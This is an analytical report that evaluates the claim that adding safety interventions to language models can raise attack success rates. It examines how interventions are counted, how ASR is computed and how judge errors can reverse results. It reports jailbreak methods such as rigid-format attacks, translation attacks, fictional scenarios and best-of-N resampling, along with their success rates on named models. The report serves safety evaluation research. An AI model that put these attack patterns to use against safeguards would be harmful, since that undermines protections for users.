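# Does adding safety interventions make a language model measurably safer?

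## The claim that more safeguards can make a model less safe

A large language model is a program that continues the text it receives. Some requests lead it to produce text that can hurt people, such as instructions for making a weapon. A safety intervention is anything developers add to the model, or to the system around it, to reduce harmful output. Most products combine several of these interventions.

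Safety training changes the model itself. Developers train it further on examples of good responses to dangerous requests (supervised fine-tuning), or they have people rate its responses and train it toward the higher-rated ones (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). A system prompt doesn't change the model. It is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation, which might tell the model to refuse requests for malware. A filter is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or responses before they reach the user, and can block either. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) similarly distinguishes training-based defenses from those that act while the model is running.

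Testers usually measure safety by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attacks that yield a response judged harmful. If a tester sends 200 attacks and a judge (a person, a set of rules or another model) marks 30 of the responses as harmful, the ASR is 15%. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Comparing rates from different tests can be misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on poor measurements or on comparing results that aren't comparable.

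The claim is that adding an intervention can raise the attack success rate (ASR), although one would expect it to lower the rate or, at worst, leave it unchanged. Suppose the ASR is 40% with no interventions, 22% with one, 12% with two and 9% with three. If a fourth lowers it to 8.8%, the returns have diminished but the ASR is still falling. If the fourth raises it to 14%, the curve is non-monotonic because it falls and then rises. Three is then the turning point, the number of interventions beyond which adding another raises the ASR.

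### The Safety Polypharmacy Hypothesis

In March 2026, Failure-First, a small research group that tests AI systems for failures, published a report proposing that adding safeguards can, past some point, make a model less safe. It called this the Safety Polypharmacy Hypothesis, after the medical term for taking many drugs at once. Two drugs that are each safe can be dangerous together, and a patient on many drugs is exposed to many combinations. The group puts the rate of adverse drug reactions at roughly 4–6% for patients on two to four drugs, 10–15% for those on five to nine, and 25–35% for those on ten or more. It argues that at some point the harm from extra reactions outweighs the benefit of the next drug.

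The medical evidence is less clear than this. Judging by its title, the paper the group cites for its top bracket is about potential interactions in older inpatients, not reactions that happened. Doctors also disagree about where polypharmacy begins. Five or more drugs is the most common definition, but *What is polypharmacy?* (Masnoon, Shakib and colleagues, 2017) reports no consensus, and *Polypharmacy in older adults*, a narrative review, gives thresholds from two drugs to eleven.

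A more serious difficulty is that sicker people take more drugs. *Incidence and Effects of Polypharmacy on Clinical Outcome among Patients Aged 80+* links higher drug counts to more adverse reactions, but also describes polypharmacy as a possible indicator of worsening health. *Polypharmacy, hospitalization, and mortality risk*, a national cohort study, still found more hospital admissions and deaths among patients taking many drugs after matching them with patients who had a similar propensity to do so. This partly answers the objection, but matching can only account for recorded differences. Many patients also need several drugs, which *Prevalence and factors associated with polypharmacy* calls appropriate polypharmacy. The direct test would be to take patients off drugs and see whether they improve, but *Deprescribing*, a report on a Danish symposium, finds limited evidence on this and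 calls the size of any safety gain unknown. So even in medicine, the association between more drugs and more harm doesn't establish that fewer drugs would be safer.

The formal version of the hypothesis uses a few symbols. S is the set of safety interventions in force on a system, and |S| is how many there are. V(S) is the system's total vulnerability, the probability of harm across all kinds of attack. For a new intervention s, B(s | S) is the marginal benefit of adding it to S, and R(s | S) is the marginal risk that it adds. R has two parts: weaknesses that s creates alone, and weaknesses that exist only when s meets something already in S. Put together, these definitions imply

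V(S ∪ {s}) = V(S) − B(s | S) + R(s | S)

The hypothesis is that B exceeds R until the number of interventions, |S|, reaches some threshold N\*, and that R exceeds B from then on. Vulnerability would therefore fall until there are N\* interventions and then rise.

An experiment can measure V before and after adding an intervention, but this gives only the difference between B and R, not their separate values. The statement also treats V as a function of the number of interventions, although V depends on which ones are used. Six interventions can form 20 different sets of three, and there is no reason to expect all 20 to leave a model equally vulnerable. Failure-First acknowledges this, says that the order of addition may matter too, and lists among its limitations that no single meaningful N\* may exist.

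The hypothesis is that safeguards can interact harmfully, even though each may be beneficial alone. A developer who tests every safeguard separately could therefore find no problems and still ship a bad combination. This seems a reasonable worry, but only harm caused by interactions would support the hypothesis. An intervention that is harmful by itself will raise the harm rate whether it is added first or tenth, so that increase is not evidence that accumulating safeguards makes a model less safe.

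### What the number of pairs can and cannot show

Much of the hypothesis's appeal comes from how quickly the number of possible pairs grows as interventions are added. N interventions form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so two interventions have one pair, five have ten and ten have 45. In a plain-language version of the report, Failure-First says that possible drug interactions grow quadratically while the benefit grows "at best linearly".

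The formula counts pairs that could interact, so it gives 45 whether all the pairs conflict, none of them do, or they reinforce one another. Two blocking filters, for instance, count as a pair. But each can only stop a request or response and doesn't change what it lets through, so it is hard to see how the second would make the first more dangerous. Failure-First concedes the equivalent point for drugs, where many possible interactions have no clinical significance.

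A toy model shows that the claim depends on how much each pair of interventions changes the harm rate, which has to be measured because counting pairs doesn't reveal it. Suppose each intervention lowers the harm rate by b percentage points and each pair adds c points back. With N interventions in force, the next one changes the harm rate by cN − b, so the rate starts to rise once N exceeds b/c. If b is 1 and c is 0.1, that happens at about ten interventions. If c is 0.01, it happens at about a hundred, far more than any plausible product would have. If c is zero or negative, it never happens.

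### The three predictions

The first prediction is that models with more safety interventions will show a wider gap between the success rate of attacks that demand the answer in a rigid format, such as structured data, and that of standard attacks. Failure-First reports gaps of 20 to 40 percentage points for leading models and near zero for models with little or no safety training, but notes that the leading models also refuse more to begin with.

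However, the gap is a poor measure of harm. The lightly trained models have no gap because they comply with both kinds of attack. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 90% of attacks of each kind, and safety training cuts this to 8% for standard attacks and 30% for formatted ones. The gap grows from zero to 22 points even though both rates fall sharply, so the first prediction could be true even if every safeguard helps.

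The second and central prediction is that, at some level, adding one more intervention raises V(S). This is weaker than the formal statement, which requires every addition past N\* to do net damage, because a single increase would satisfy it. The supporting evidence was a pilot meant to vary the amount of safety instruction given to three models, with five runs per arm. In the most extreme case, the ASR rose from 0% to 100% with the instructions. But Failure-First later disclosed in its Report 172 that the model could not see any safety instructions in any of the earlier runs in that benchmark series. The instructions therefore cannot have caused the increase, so I would give this pilot no weight.

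The third prediction is that, for at least some pairs of interventions, the added risk of using both exceeds the sum of their separate added risks. This can be true even if there is no turning point. Suppose the harm rate is 40% with no protection, 25% with one intervention alone and 30% with another alone. If their effects simply added up, using both would lower the rate to 15%. If the measured rate is 22%, there is an adverse interaction of 7 percentage points, but the system is still safer with both than with either alone.

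### The evidence from three pairs

Failure-First offers three pairwise interactions as suggestive evidence. The first is between RLHF and content filtering. The group argues that RLHF teaches models to attach disclaimers to harmful answers, and that filters then class those answers as partly safe. Its evidence is that 50% of 58 valid runs received the verdict "partial". The runs came from vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into robot actions. The test had no comparison arm without RLHF and none without a filter, and the group graded the runs itself instead of using a filter from a working product. The figure therefore shows little beyond how often caution and compliance appeared in the same response.

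Even if masking is real, it does not necessarily make a system less safe overall. The group itself models harm as the chance that the model complies, times the chance that the evaluator misses it, times the chance that the machine carries out the action. If training cuts compliance from 60% to 30% while the miss rate rises from 20% to 30%, the product of those two factors still falls from 12% to 9%.

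The second pair is safety training and format compliance. Attacks that impose a rigid format succeeded 30.4% of the time on Claude, 42.1% on Codex and 23.8% on Gemini, while standard attacks on the same models succeeded less than 10% of the time. (The report gives no version numbers, and the tests date from March 2026 or earlier.) Developers teach models to follow formats because users want structured output, so format compliance is a capability rather than a safeguard. The result looks like a real weakness in safety training, but it does not show one safeguard undermining another.

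The third pair comes from outside the group and is the closest in form to the evidence the hypothesis requires. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated conversations among groups of ten AI agents. Failure-First cites the work as showing that adding a second intervention to alignment, instructions to address people as individuals, backfired in 15 of 16 languages, with an effect size of +0.771 for Japanese. Both numbers actually describe what happened as more agents received the same safety prompt, with no second intervention. Fukui tried those instructions in only two languages. In Japanese, scores on an index of group behavior were worse than with the safety prompt alone, but the confidence interval for the difference (−0.414 to 1.156) includes zero.

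The group does not present any of this as proof. Its report states outright: "The SPH has not been tested."

### Later reports, and the group behind them

Failure-First describes a later document, Report 285, as the first empirical analysis of the hypothesis. The report's public page contains only a one-sentence summary, with no results. It lists a controlled experiment of 120 runs on three models at four defense levels, 14,914 runs on 22 models with their safety behavior deliberately removed, and an analysis of 53,831 graded runs. Only the controlled experiment appears to test the effect of adding safeguards.

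The experiment cited for this claim probably didn't test the effect of adding more safeguards. Failure-First's Report 174 gives full results for what is presumably the same experiment, since the numbers of runs, models and levels match. Its four levels were no safety prompt and three alternative wordings of one, so no run combined one added safeguard with another. After a language model regraded the responses, the harm rate was lower with each wording than with no safety prompt.

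Failure-First's other writing is less careful than its original report. In a brief covering the same week in March, the group asserts that the relationship between safety investment and outcome is non-monotonic, and that the conditions for this are "now empirically characterised from multiple independent directions". Its *When Defenses Backfire* has a section headed "Defense Stacking Produces Zero Net Protection", which is a much stronger claim than the data support. The section is based on an experiment that compared different system prompts.

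The claim comes from Failure-First, a group with one human member, Adrian Wedd, in Tasmania. The other "team members" on its website are sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, each with its own brief. The group sells red-teaming, safety audits and monitoring, and lists assessments at 5,000 to 50,000 Australian dollars. Its report recommends that standards bodies require audits for harmful interactions between safeguards, which is close to the services it sells. This is a reason to want the claim replicated, but not to dismiss it.

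Unreliable grading is a more damaging problem. Failure-First acknowledges that one of the small models that graded its robot runs was accurate 15% of the time, and that another wrongly flagged 30.8% of harmless cases. It also reports that its keyword-based grading overstated attack success about fourfold compared with grading by a language model. To its credit, the group publishes these figures and has proposed an experiment, estimated to cost $54, that could refute its hypothesis.

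### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who argue that "too much safety backfires" may have any of four things in mind. Each calls for a different experiment.

| Claim | What changes | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of intervention raise harm | The number of distinct interventions in force | The model, the attacks and the dose of each existing intervention |
| A larger dose raises harm | The amount of a single intervention, such as the number of safety examples in training | The model, the attacks and all other interventions |
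| A different order raises harm | The sequence in which developers apply the same interventions | The model, the attacks and the set of interventions |
| A newer model generation is less safe | The model | The attacks and the interventions around the model |

N\* concerns the number of different kinds of safeguard. A patient who swallows ten tablets of one drug has taken an overdose but is still on one drug. Similarly, if a system prompt with fifty safety rules does worse than one with five, the developer has learned about system prompts but not about whether to add a filter. Fukui's Japanese result is about dose, since the safety prompt stayed the same and only the share of agents receiving it changed. Fukui also looked for a threshold across 16 languages and found that a line with a bend fitted no better than a straight one. Neither result supports or refutes the polypharmacy hypothesis,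 because both come from varying the dose of one safeguard.

*Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 144 ordered compositions of six defenses on six models, covering safety, privacy and fairness. The effects varied with the pair, the order and the model. In some cases the later defense counteracted changes inside the model that had supported the earlier protection. This is better evidence for the hypothesis's premise than anything in the original report, because it shows that defenses can conflict, but it does not locate a turning point. If A followed by B protects less well than B followed by A, the number of interventions cannot explain the difference, because it is two in both cases.

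Comparisons between generations are the easiest to misread. The first prediction compares Claude and GPT models with base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, which differ in size, training data and ability as well as in safeguards. A newer model might give more harmful answers because it can answer questions its predecessor could not, or fewer because its safety training is better. Neither result isolates the effect of the number of interventions, which outsiders usually cannot see for a proprietary system. A developer who releases a new model with a longer system prompt and an extra filter has changed the generation, the dose and the count at once, and comparing attack success rates before and after the release cannot show how much each change contributed.

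## Deciding what counts as one intervention

To test whether a fourth safeguard does harm, an evaluator has to decide which components count as safeguards. Failure-First proposes two ladders, which are series of tests where each test adds one component to the same model. An output classifier, which filters the model's responses, comes fourth in one ladder and fifth in the other, because the longer ladder adds instructions to follow a format before it. Those instructions shouldn't count, because format compliance is a capability rather than a safeguard. The longer ladder's first component, training in following instructions, shouldn't count either. Without these two components, the classifier comes third in that ladder. If the ASR rose when the classifier was added, the turning point, meaning the number of safeguards after which another does harm, would be two, three or four, depending on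 which components were counted.

### Where one intervention ends and the next begins

Safety training is the hardest case to count. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists three new training methods. Safe completion trains a model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, deliberative alignment trains it to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and instruction hierarchy trains it to prioritize some instructions over others. An evaluator could count these as one intervention or three.

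Filters are also hard to count. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used the single name Constitutional Classifiers for safeguards that check both requests and responses. The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines separate classifiers with probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity. Filters could also be counted by topic, in which case the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 could count as five filters instead of one. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of Anthropic's June 2026 release, they flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and building advanced AI.

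One workable rule is to count two components separately if they use different mechanisms or act at different points, and if each would still work without the other. Under this rule, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF are two interventions, since a developer can train a model with only one of them. Five rules in a system prompt are one intervention, because they all reach the model in the same text. A classifier that checks both requests and responses counts as two, because an evaluator can switch off one check and keep the other.

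Some evidence supports counting the two checks separately. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested the WildGuard filter in both positions on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. It cut the attack success rate by an average of 79.9% when it screened requests and 70.8% when it screened requests together with their responses. A record that lists only "WildGuard" therefore omits the filter's position, which affects the result.

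This counting rule is only a convention. A researcher who wants to know whether the rules in a system prompt interfere with one another could reasonably count five rules as five interventions. But the evaluator should choose the convention before running the tests. Someone who chooses it afterwards can try several groupings of the components and keep whichever one produces a turning point.

### Dose, position and order

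A count of interventions omits three things that an experiment can vary separately: dose, position and order.

The unit of dose depends on the kind of intervention. For a system prompt, it might be the number of rules, and for a filter, its blocking threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, states that the model's updated safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, an adjustment that a simple count of interventions would miss.

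Position is the point at which an intervention acts, such as during training, on the request or on the response. Order covers both the sequence in which components process a text and the sequence of training stages. Order matters when one component changes what the next one receives. Luo and Han tested two defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 that alter the user's request before the model reads it. Alone, the defenses cut the attack success rate by 12.1% and 18.1%. Together, they cut it by 30.5% in one order and 21.9% in the other. By contrast, if two filters check the same text and either can block it, they stop the same requests whichever goes first.

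Two invented cases show what goes wrong when an evaluator records only the count. In the first, system A has supervised fine-tuning, a safety system prompt and a filter on responses. System B has RLHF, a list of forbidden phrases and a filter on requests. Both have three interventions, and they share none. A tester sends each system 100 plain harmful requests and 100 disguised ones:

| System | Harmful responses to plain requests | Harmful responses to disguised requests | ASR |
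|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 10% |
| B | 2 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 25% |

Systems A and B both count as having three interventions, but their average attack success rate (ASR) of 17.5% matches neither system's actual rate. Suppose a third system has four interventions and an ASR of 20%. The fourth intervention would appear harmful in a comparison with A and helpful in a comparison with B, even though the third system was not made by adding an intervention to either one.

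In the second case, a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 safety examples, then adds a system prompt and a response filter, which makes three interventions. Suppose the developer had paused the training after 5,000 examples, saved its exact state, and later resumed with the remaining examples in the same order. The finished model and its ASR would be the same, but the training log would show two stages, and anyone who counted stages would get four interventions. If the turning point were three, this count would put the system past it even though the system hadn't changed. Recording the training as one intervention with a dose of 10,000 examples avoids this problem.

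### How little one ladder samples

Suppose a developer has six optional interventions. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, including using none, and 6! = 720 orders in which to add all six. A ladder that starts with none and adds one at a time covers seven of these combinations and one of these orders.

The hypothesis is about the effect of adding an intervention, and the ladder tests an even smaller share of the possible additions. Each of the six interventions can be added to any of the 32 subsets of the other five, which makes 192 possible additions, and the ladder tests six of them. It also ties each number of interventions to a particular component, so if the fourth component is harmful by itself, four looks like a turning point. To tell whether the component or the number is responsible, the evaluator has to add the same component at other points or put a different component fourth.

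A single ladder also cannot measure an interaction, because a ladder that adds A and then B never tests B alone. Failure-First's plan has this problem. It would test for a harmful interaction by comparing the share of "partial" verdicts at level 4 with the sum of the shares at levels 2 and 3. But level 3 already includes everything in level 2, so the sum counts the effects of the earlier training twice.

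Testing more subsets can be inexpensive. Failure-First budgets for 150 runs at each level of its ladder, at about six cents a run. Testing all 64 subsets of six interventions would take 9,600 runs and cost about $576. To measure only the pairwise interactions, an evaluator could test the empty set, the six single interventions and the 15 pairs, which would take 3,300 runs and cost about $198. These prices assume that the evaluator can switch every intervention on and off cheaply, as with prompts and filters. Training stages are far more expensive to test, because each combination needs its own trained model.

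The order of interventions needs testing only when it changes the finished system. A system prompt and a blocking filter make the same system whichever the developer installs first. Changing the order of training stages may produce a different system, because each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. If order mattered for all six interventions, there would be 1,957 distinct systems to test instead of 64.

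### What developers disclose

Outsiders often can't even list the interventions on a commercial model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they make public, is the broadest survey of the problem, and its newest edition dates from December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The results for safeguards were as follows:

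| What the company made public | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A list of the safeguards it adds after pretraining | 8 |
| Which risk each of those safeguards addresses | 5 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat those tests | 0 |

About half the companies disclosed the stages of training, fewer than in earlier editions. The average score across all indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but this overstates the decline because Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter and kept only nine unchanged. According to Stanford CRFM's official summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The edition covers models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are well behind those now on sale.

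Open weights solve part of the problem because an evaluator can download the model, run it, and control the system prompt and filters. The evaluator still depends on the developer for an account of the training. Alibaba and Meta both release the weights of their main models, and both scored zero on the index's five indicators for model safeguards.

Newer surveys don't fill the gap. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited 41 model entries against 24 of the index's indicators, but covered only pretraining, and most safety training takes place later. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. Regulators may therefore learn things about a safeguard stack that independent evaluators don't.

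System cards give more detail, though unevenly. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes how its cybersecurity filter works. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model. The filter then uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. Under the rule above, this is one intervention because nothing would reach the second model without the probe. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the flagged request. A tester who sends harmful cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1 may therefore be grading Opus 4.8's answers.

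The same card's section on the training process has one sentence about safety training, which says that post-training and fine-tuning aimed to align the model's behavior with the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The section doesn't give the number of stages, their order or the amount of data. The card also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, improved the handling of harmful requests. Someone who tests the model through another channel may therefore be testing a system with one fewer intervention.

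Even the word "safeguards" is used inconsistently. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser restrictions for vetted users. The card describes Mythos in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. But it also reports that Mythos refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so Mythos must have at least some safety training. A reader who took "no safeguards" literally would wrongly count zero interventions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current versions, with one underlying model to which Fable adds cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Comparing the two could show the combined effect of those safeguards, but only people with access to Mythos can do this.

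A company's list of "layers" can't replace a count of interventions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists five layers: developing policies, influencing training, testing for harmful outputs, enforcing policies in real time and identifying new kinds of misuse. But writing a policy or running a test doesn't by itself change any response.

Safeguards can also change after release. Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with interventions that altered some answers about AI development without notifying the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and later noted that the company had backed down after protests from researchers. According to the 11 June changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, an earlier version of the card described the initial form of these safeguards. Two people who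 tested Fable 5 a week apart may therefore have tested different systems. Luo and Han point out that providers may also adjust safeguards for individual accounts.

### A record for each system

Describing a system with one entry for each intervention is more useful than giving only a count, because the entries provide the count as well as details that can't be recovered from it. If the developer hasn't disclosed a detail, the evaluator should mark it as undisclosed instead of guessing. The last field shows whether the evaluator observed something by switching a component on and off, inferred it from the model's behavior, or took it from the developer's report. The two right-hand columns give sample entries for Fable 5.1, based on its system card.

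| Field | What to enter | Cybersecurity filter | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | The mechanism | Filter: a probe and a language model | Post-training and fine-tuning; methods not disclosed |
| Stage | The point at which it acts | While the model is in use | After pretraining |
| Dose | The amount, with its unit | Threshold not disclosed; more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 | Not disclosed |
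| Order | What comes before and after it | Probe, then language model, then Opus 4.8 on most interfaces | Before the filter; order of training stages not disclosed |
| Version | The model version and the date of the test or document | Fable 5.1; card of 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1; card of 1 September 2026 |
| On or off | Its state during the test | On in Fable 5.1; off in Anthropic's cybersecurity capability tests, which used Mythos 5.1 | On in both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
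| Observed or inferred | Observed, reported by the developer, or inferred | Reported | Existence reported; presence in Mythos inferred from identical weights |

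## Choosing the measure of safety

An evaluator who knows which interventions are in use still has to choose how to measure harm. The same responses can produce a curve that falls under one measure and rises under another, so a turning point can come from the measure rather than the safeguards.

### Three ways to compute an attack success rate

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Testers often send each request several times, or try several kinds of attack on it. Luo and Han give three ways to combine the judge's verdicts into an attack success rate (ASR). Suppose there are D harmful requests, and h is 1 if the judge marks a response as harmful and 0 if not.

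The average over N attempts at each request is

ASR(average) = Σ over d and n of h(d, n) ÷ (D × N)

If a request counts as a success when any of its N attempts works, the rate is

ASR(any of N) = Σ over d of max over n of h(d, n) ÷ D

If a request counts as a success when any of V attack variants works, it is

ASR(any variant) = Σ over d of max over v of h(d, v) ÷ D

The average ASR and the any-of-100 ASR can differ widely. Suppose every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The average ASR is then 1%. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the any-of-100 ASR is about 63%.

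That 63% is the highest value an average of 1% allows. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, the any-of-100 ASR is also 1%. The any-of-100 ASR therefore depends on how the chances are spread across requests, which varies by model. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests to several older models and counted a request as a success if any try worked. The rate rose from 58% with five tries to 98% with 80 on Vicuna, but only from 7% to 11% on GPT-4o.

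An intervention can move the average ASR and the any-of-100 ASR in opposite directions by changing how the chance of compliance is spread across requests. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the others, so both ASRs are 20%. After a new intervention, the model has a 10% chance of complying on each attempt with 60 of the requests and never complies with the other 40. The average ASR falls to 6%, while the any-of-100 ASR rises to almost 60%. Whether the intervention made the model safer depends on whether attackers can keep trying.

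Chouldechova and colleagues observed something similar on two Llama 2 models when they raised the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. The single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 ASR climbed because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Testing a thousand attempts per request is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate from fewer. They assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its parameter a from the first n attempts. The predicted rate for N attempts is

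ASR(any of N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(any of n)) × (n/N)ᵃ

If the any-of-100 ASR is 40% and the parameter *a* is 0.4, the formula predicts an any-of-1,000 ASR of about 76%. With a smaller *a*, the ASR rises more slowly as attempts increase. With 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the any-of-1,000 ASR with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The value of *a* is specific to one combination of attack, model and judge, so an evaluator would have to estimate it again after adding an intervention.

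Adding variants to a test can raise the any-variant ASR but never lower it, so a tester who tries three kinds of attack on the bare model and eight on the protected one can make the protected model look worse. Luo and Han address this by fixing the total number of queries, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repetitions of each. Reporting only the best variant would leave out some successful attacks, because *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows for two families of attack that other variants succeed on requests that the best one misses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers choose their attempt budgets beforehand and report results for several, so that they can't pick the budget that gives the most convenient result.

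### How a judge's mistakes can reverse a result

A judge can miss harmful responses and can flag harmless ones. Let α be the true ASR. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses it catches, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the ASR that a tester should expect to measure with one attempt per request:

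Measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose an intervention lowers the true ASR from 20% to 15%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses both before and after. But the model now discusses the topic and warns about it, without giving anything useful, where it used to refuse in one line. The judge wrongly flags more of these longer responses as harmful, so its false-positive rate rises from 2% to 10%.

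| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 20% | 15% |
| Harmful responses caught | 0.90 × 20% = 18.0% | 0.90 × 15% = 13.5% |
| Harmless responses flagged | 0.02 × 80% = 1.6% | 0.10 × 85% = 8.5% |
| Measured ASR | 19.6% | 22.0% |

The intervention made the model five points safer, but the test shows it becoming 2.4 points less safe. If this were the fourth intervention, safety would appear to peak after the third. Any false-positive rate above about 7.2%, even one below 10%, would make this improvement look like harm.

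An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can undo the distortion by solving the formula for α:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Correcting with the new error rates gives (22 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 15%, which is the true rate. If the old false-positive rate of 2% is used instead, the result is 22.7%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected 22%. Validating the judge only on the unprotected model is therefore not enough.

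This problem affects blocking filters less because they don't rewrite responses. If a tester runs a filter over saved responses and counts each blocked one as harmless, the measured ASR can't rise, however bad the judge is. The risk is greatest for safety training and system prompts, which change how the model writes.

### How far scores move between judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge looked for stock phrases of refusal, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. For attacks that translate the request into a less common language, the judges gave success rates of 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%, respectively.

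The phrase search measures the non-refusal rate, the share of responses that aren't refusals, whether or not they are harmful. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final responses from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English. The judges also can't be ranked from lenient to strict. On an attack that uses fictional scenarios, the measured success rate was 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model.

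Larger panels of judges also disagree. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) gave the same responses to seven safety judges and measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.23 for the whole panel and ranged from 0.033 to 0.668 for pairs of judges.

When automated judges disagree, it takes human labels to show which is right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, many judges did little better than guessing. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response. On answers to plain harmful requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model. Averaging several judges didn't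 fix the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

These figures probably overstate how bad judges are in ordinary use. People labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to grade. For the same reason, the study can't show how often that first judge missed harmful responses. Still, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, so false positives are common under attack. False positives also forced Failure-First to retract a finding after regrading its responses.

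### How far scores move by chance

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices), producing 70,080 responses in total. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label.

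Changing the seed changed the label for 19.4% of requests on average at temperature 1. It still changed 7.8% at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next word. Some of these changes came from the judge. One model wrote five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and for 9 of those requests the judge did not give all five the same label.

A single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. Its ASR would be off by less than 7.5 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Verdicts were unstable for 17.8% of requests when partial answers counted as compliance, and for 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Changing this rule between levels would change the curve.

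Retraining adds more variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models on ordinary, harmless instructions and then gave them 440 unsafe requests. They repeated each training run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the share of requests that the Llama models fulfilled but made no clear difference for the Mistral models.

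A nine-point gap is larger than many of the effects that a turning-point test is meant to detect. If a developer adds a stage of safety training and the ASR rises by five points, the developer can't tell from one training run whether the stage or the random seed caused the rise. These models were small, and larger ones may vary less between seeds, but an evaluator would need to check.

The effect of repeated sampling also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 50 plain harmful requests, with no attack. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100%, 80% and 50%, while one author's informal reading put it at about 42%. Sampling more responses gives the model more chances to produce a harmful one and the judge more chances to flag a harmless one.

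### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that attacks of a certain kind succeed against the system, much as a survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for patients outside the trial. They argue that two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions.

Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities make sense to compare. To check this, the tester has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests the test represents, and what attackers know and can do. Comparing a two-year survival rate for one drug with a three-year rate for another would not make sense even with perfect data. The paper's main example is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but gave its own attack 392 tries at each request and the rival only one.

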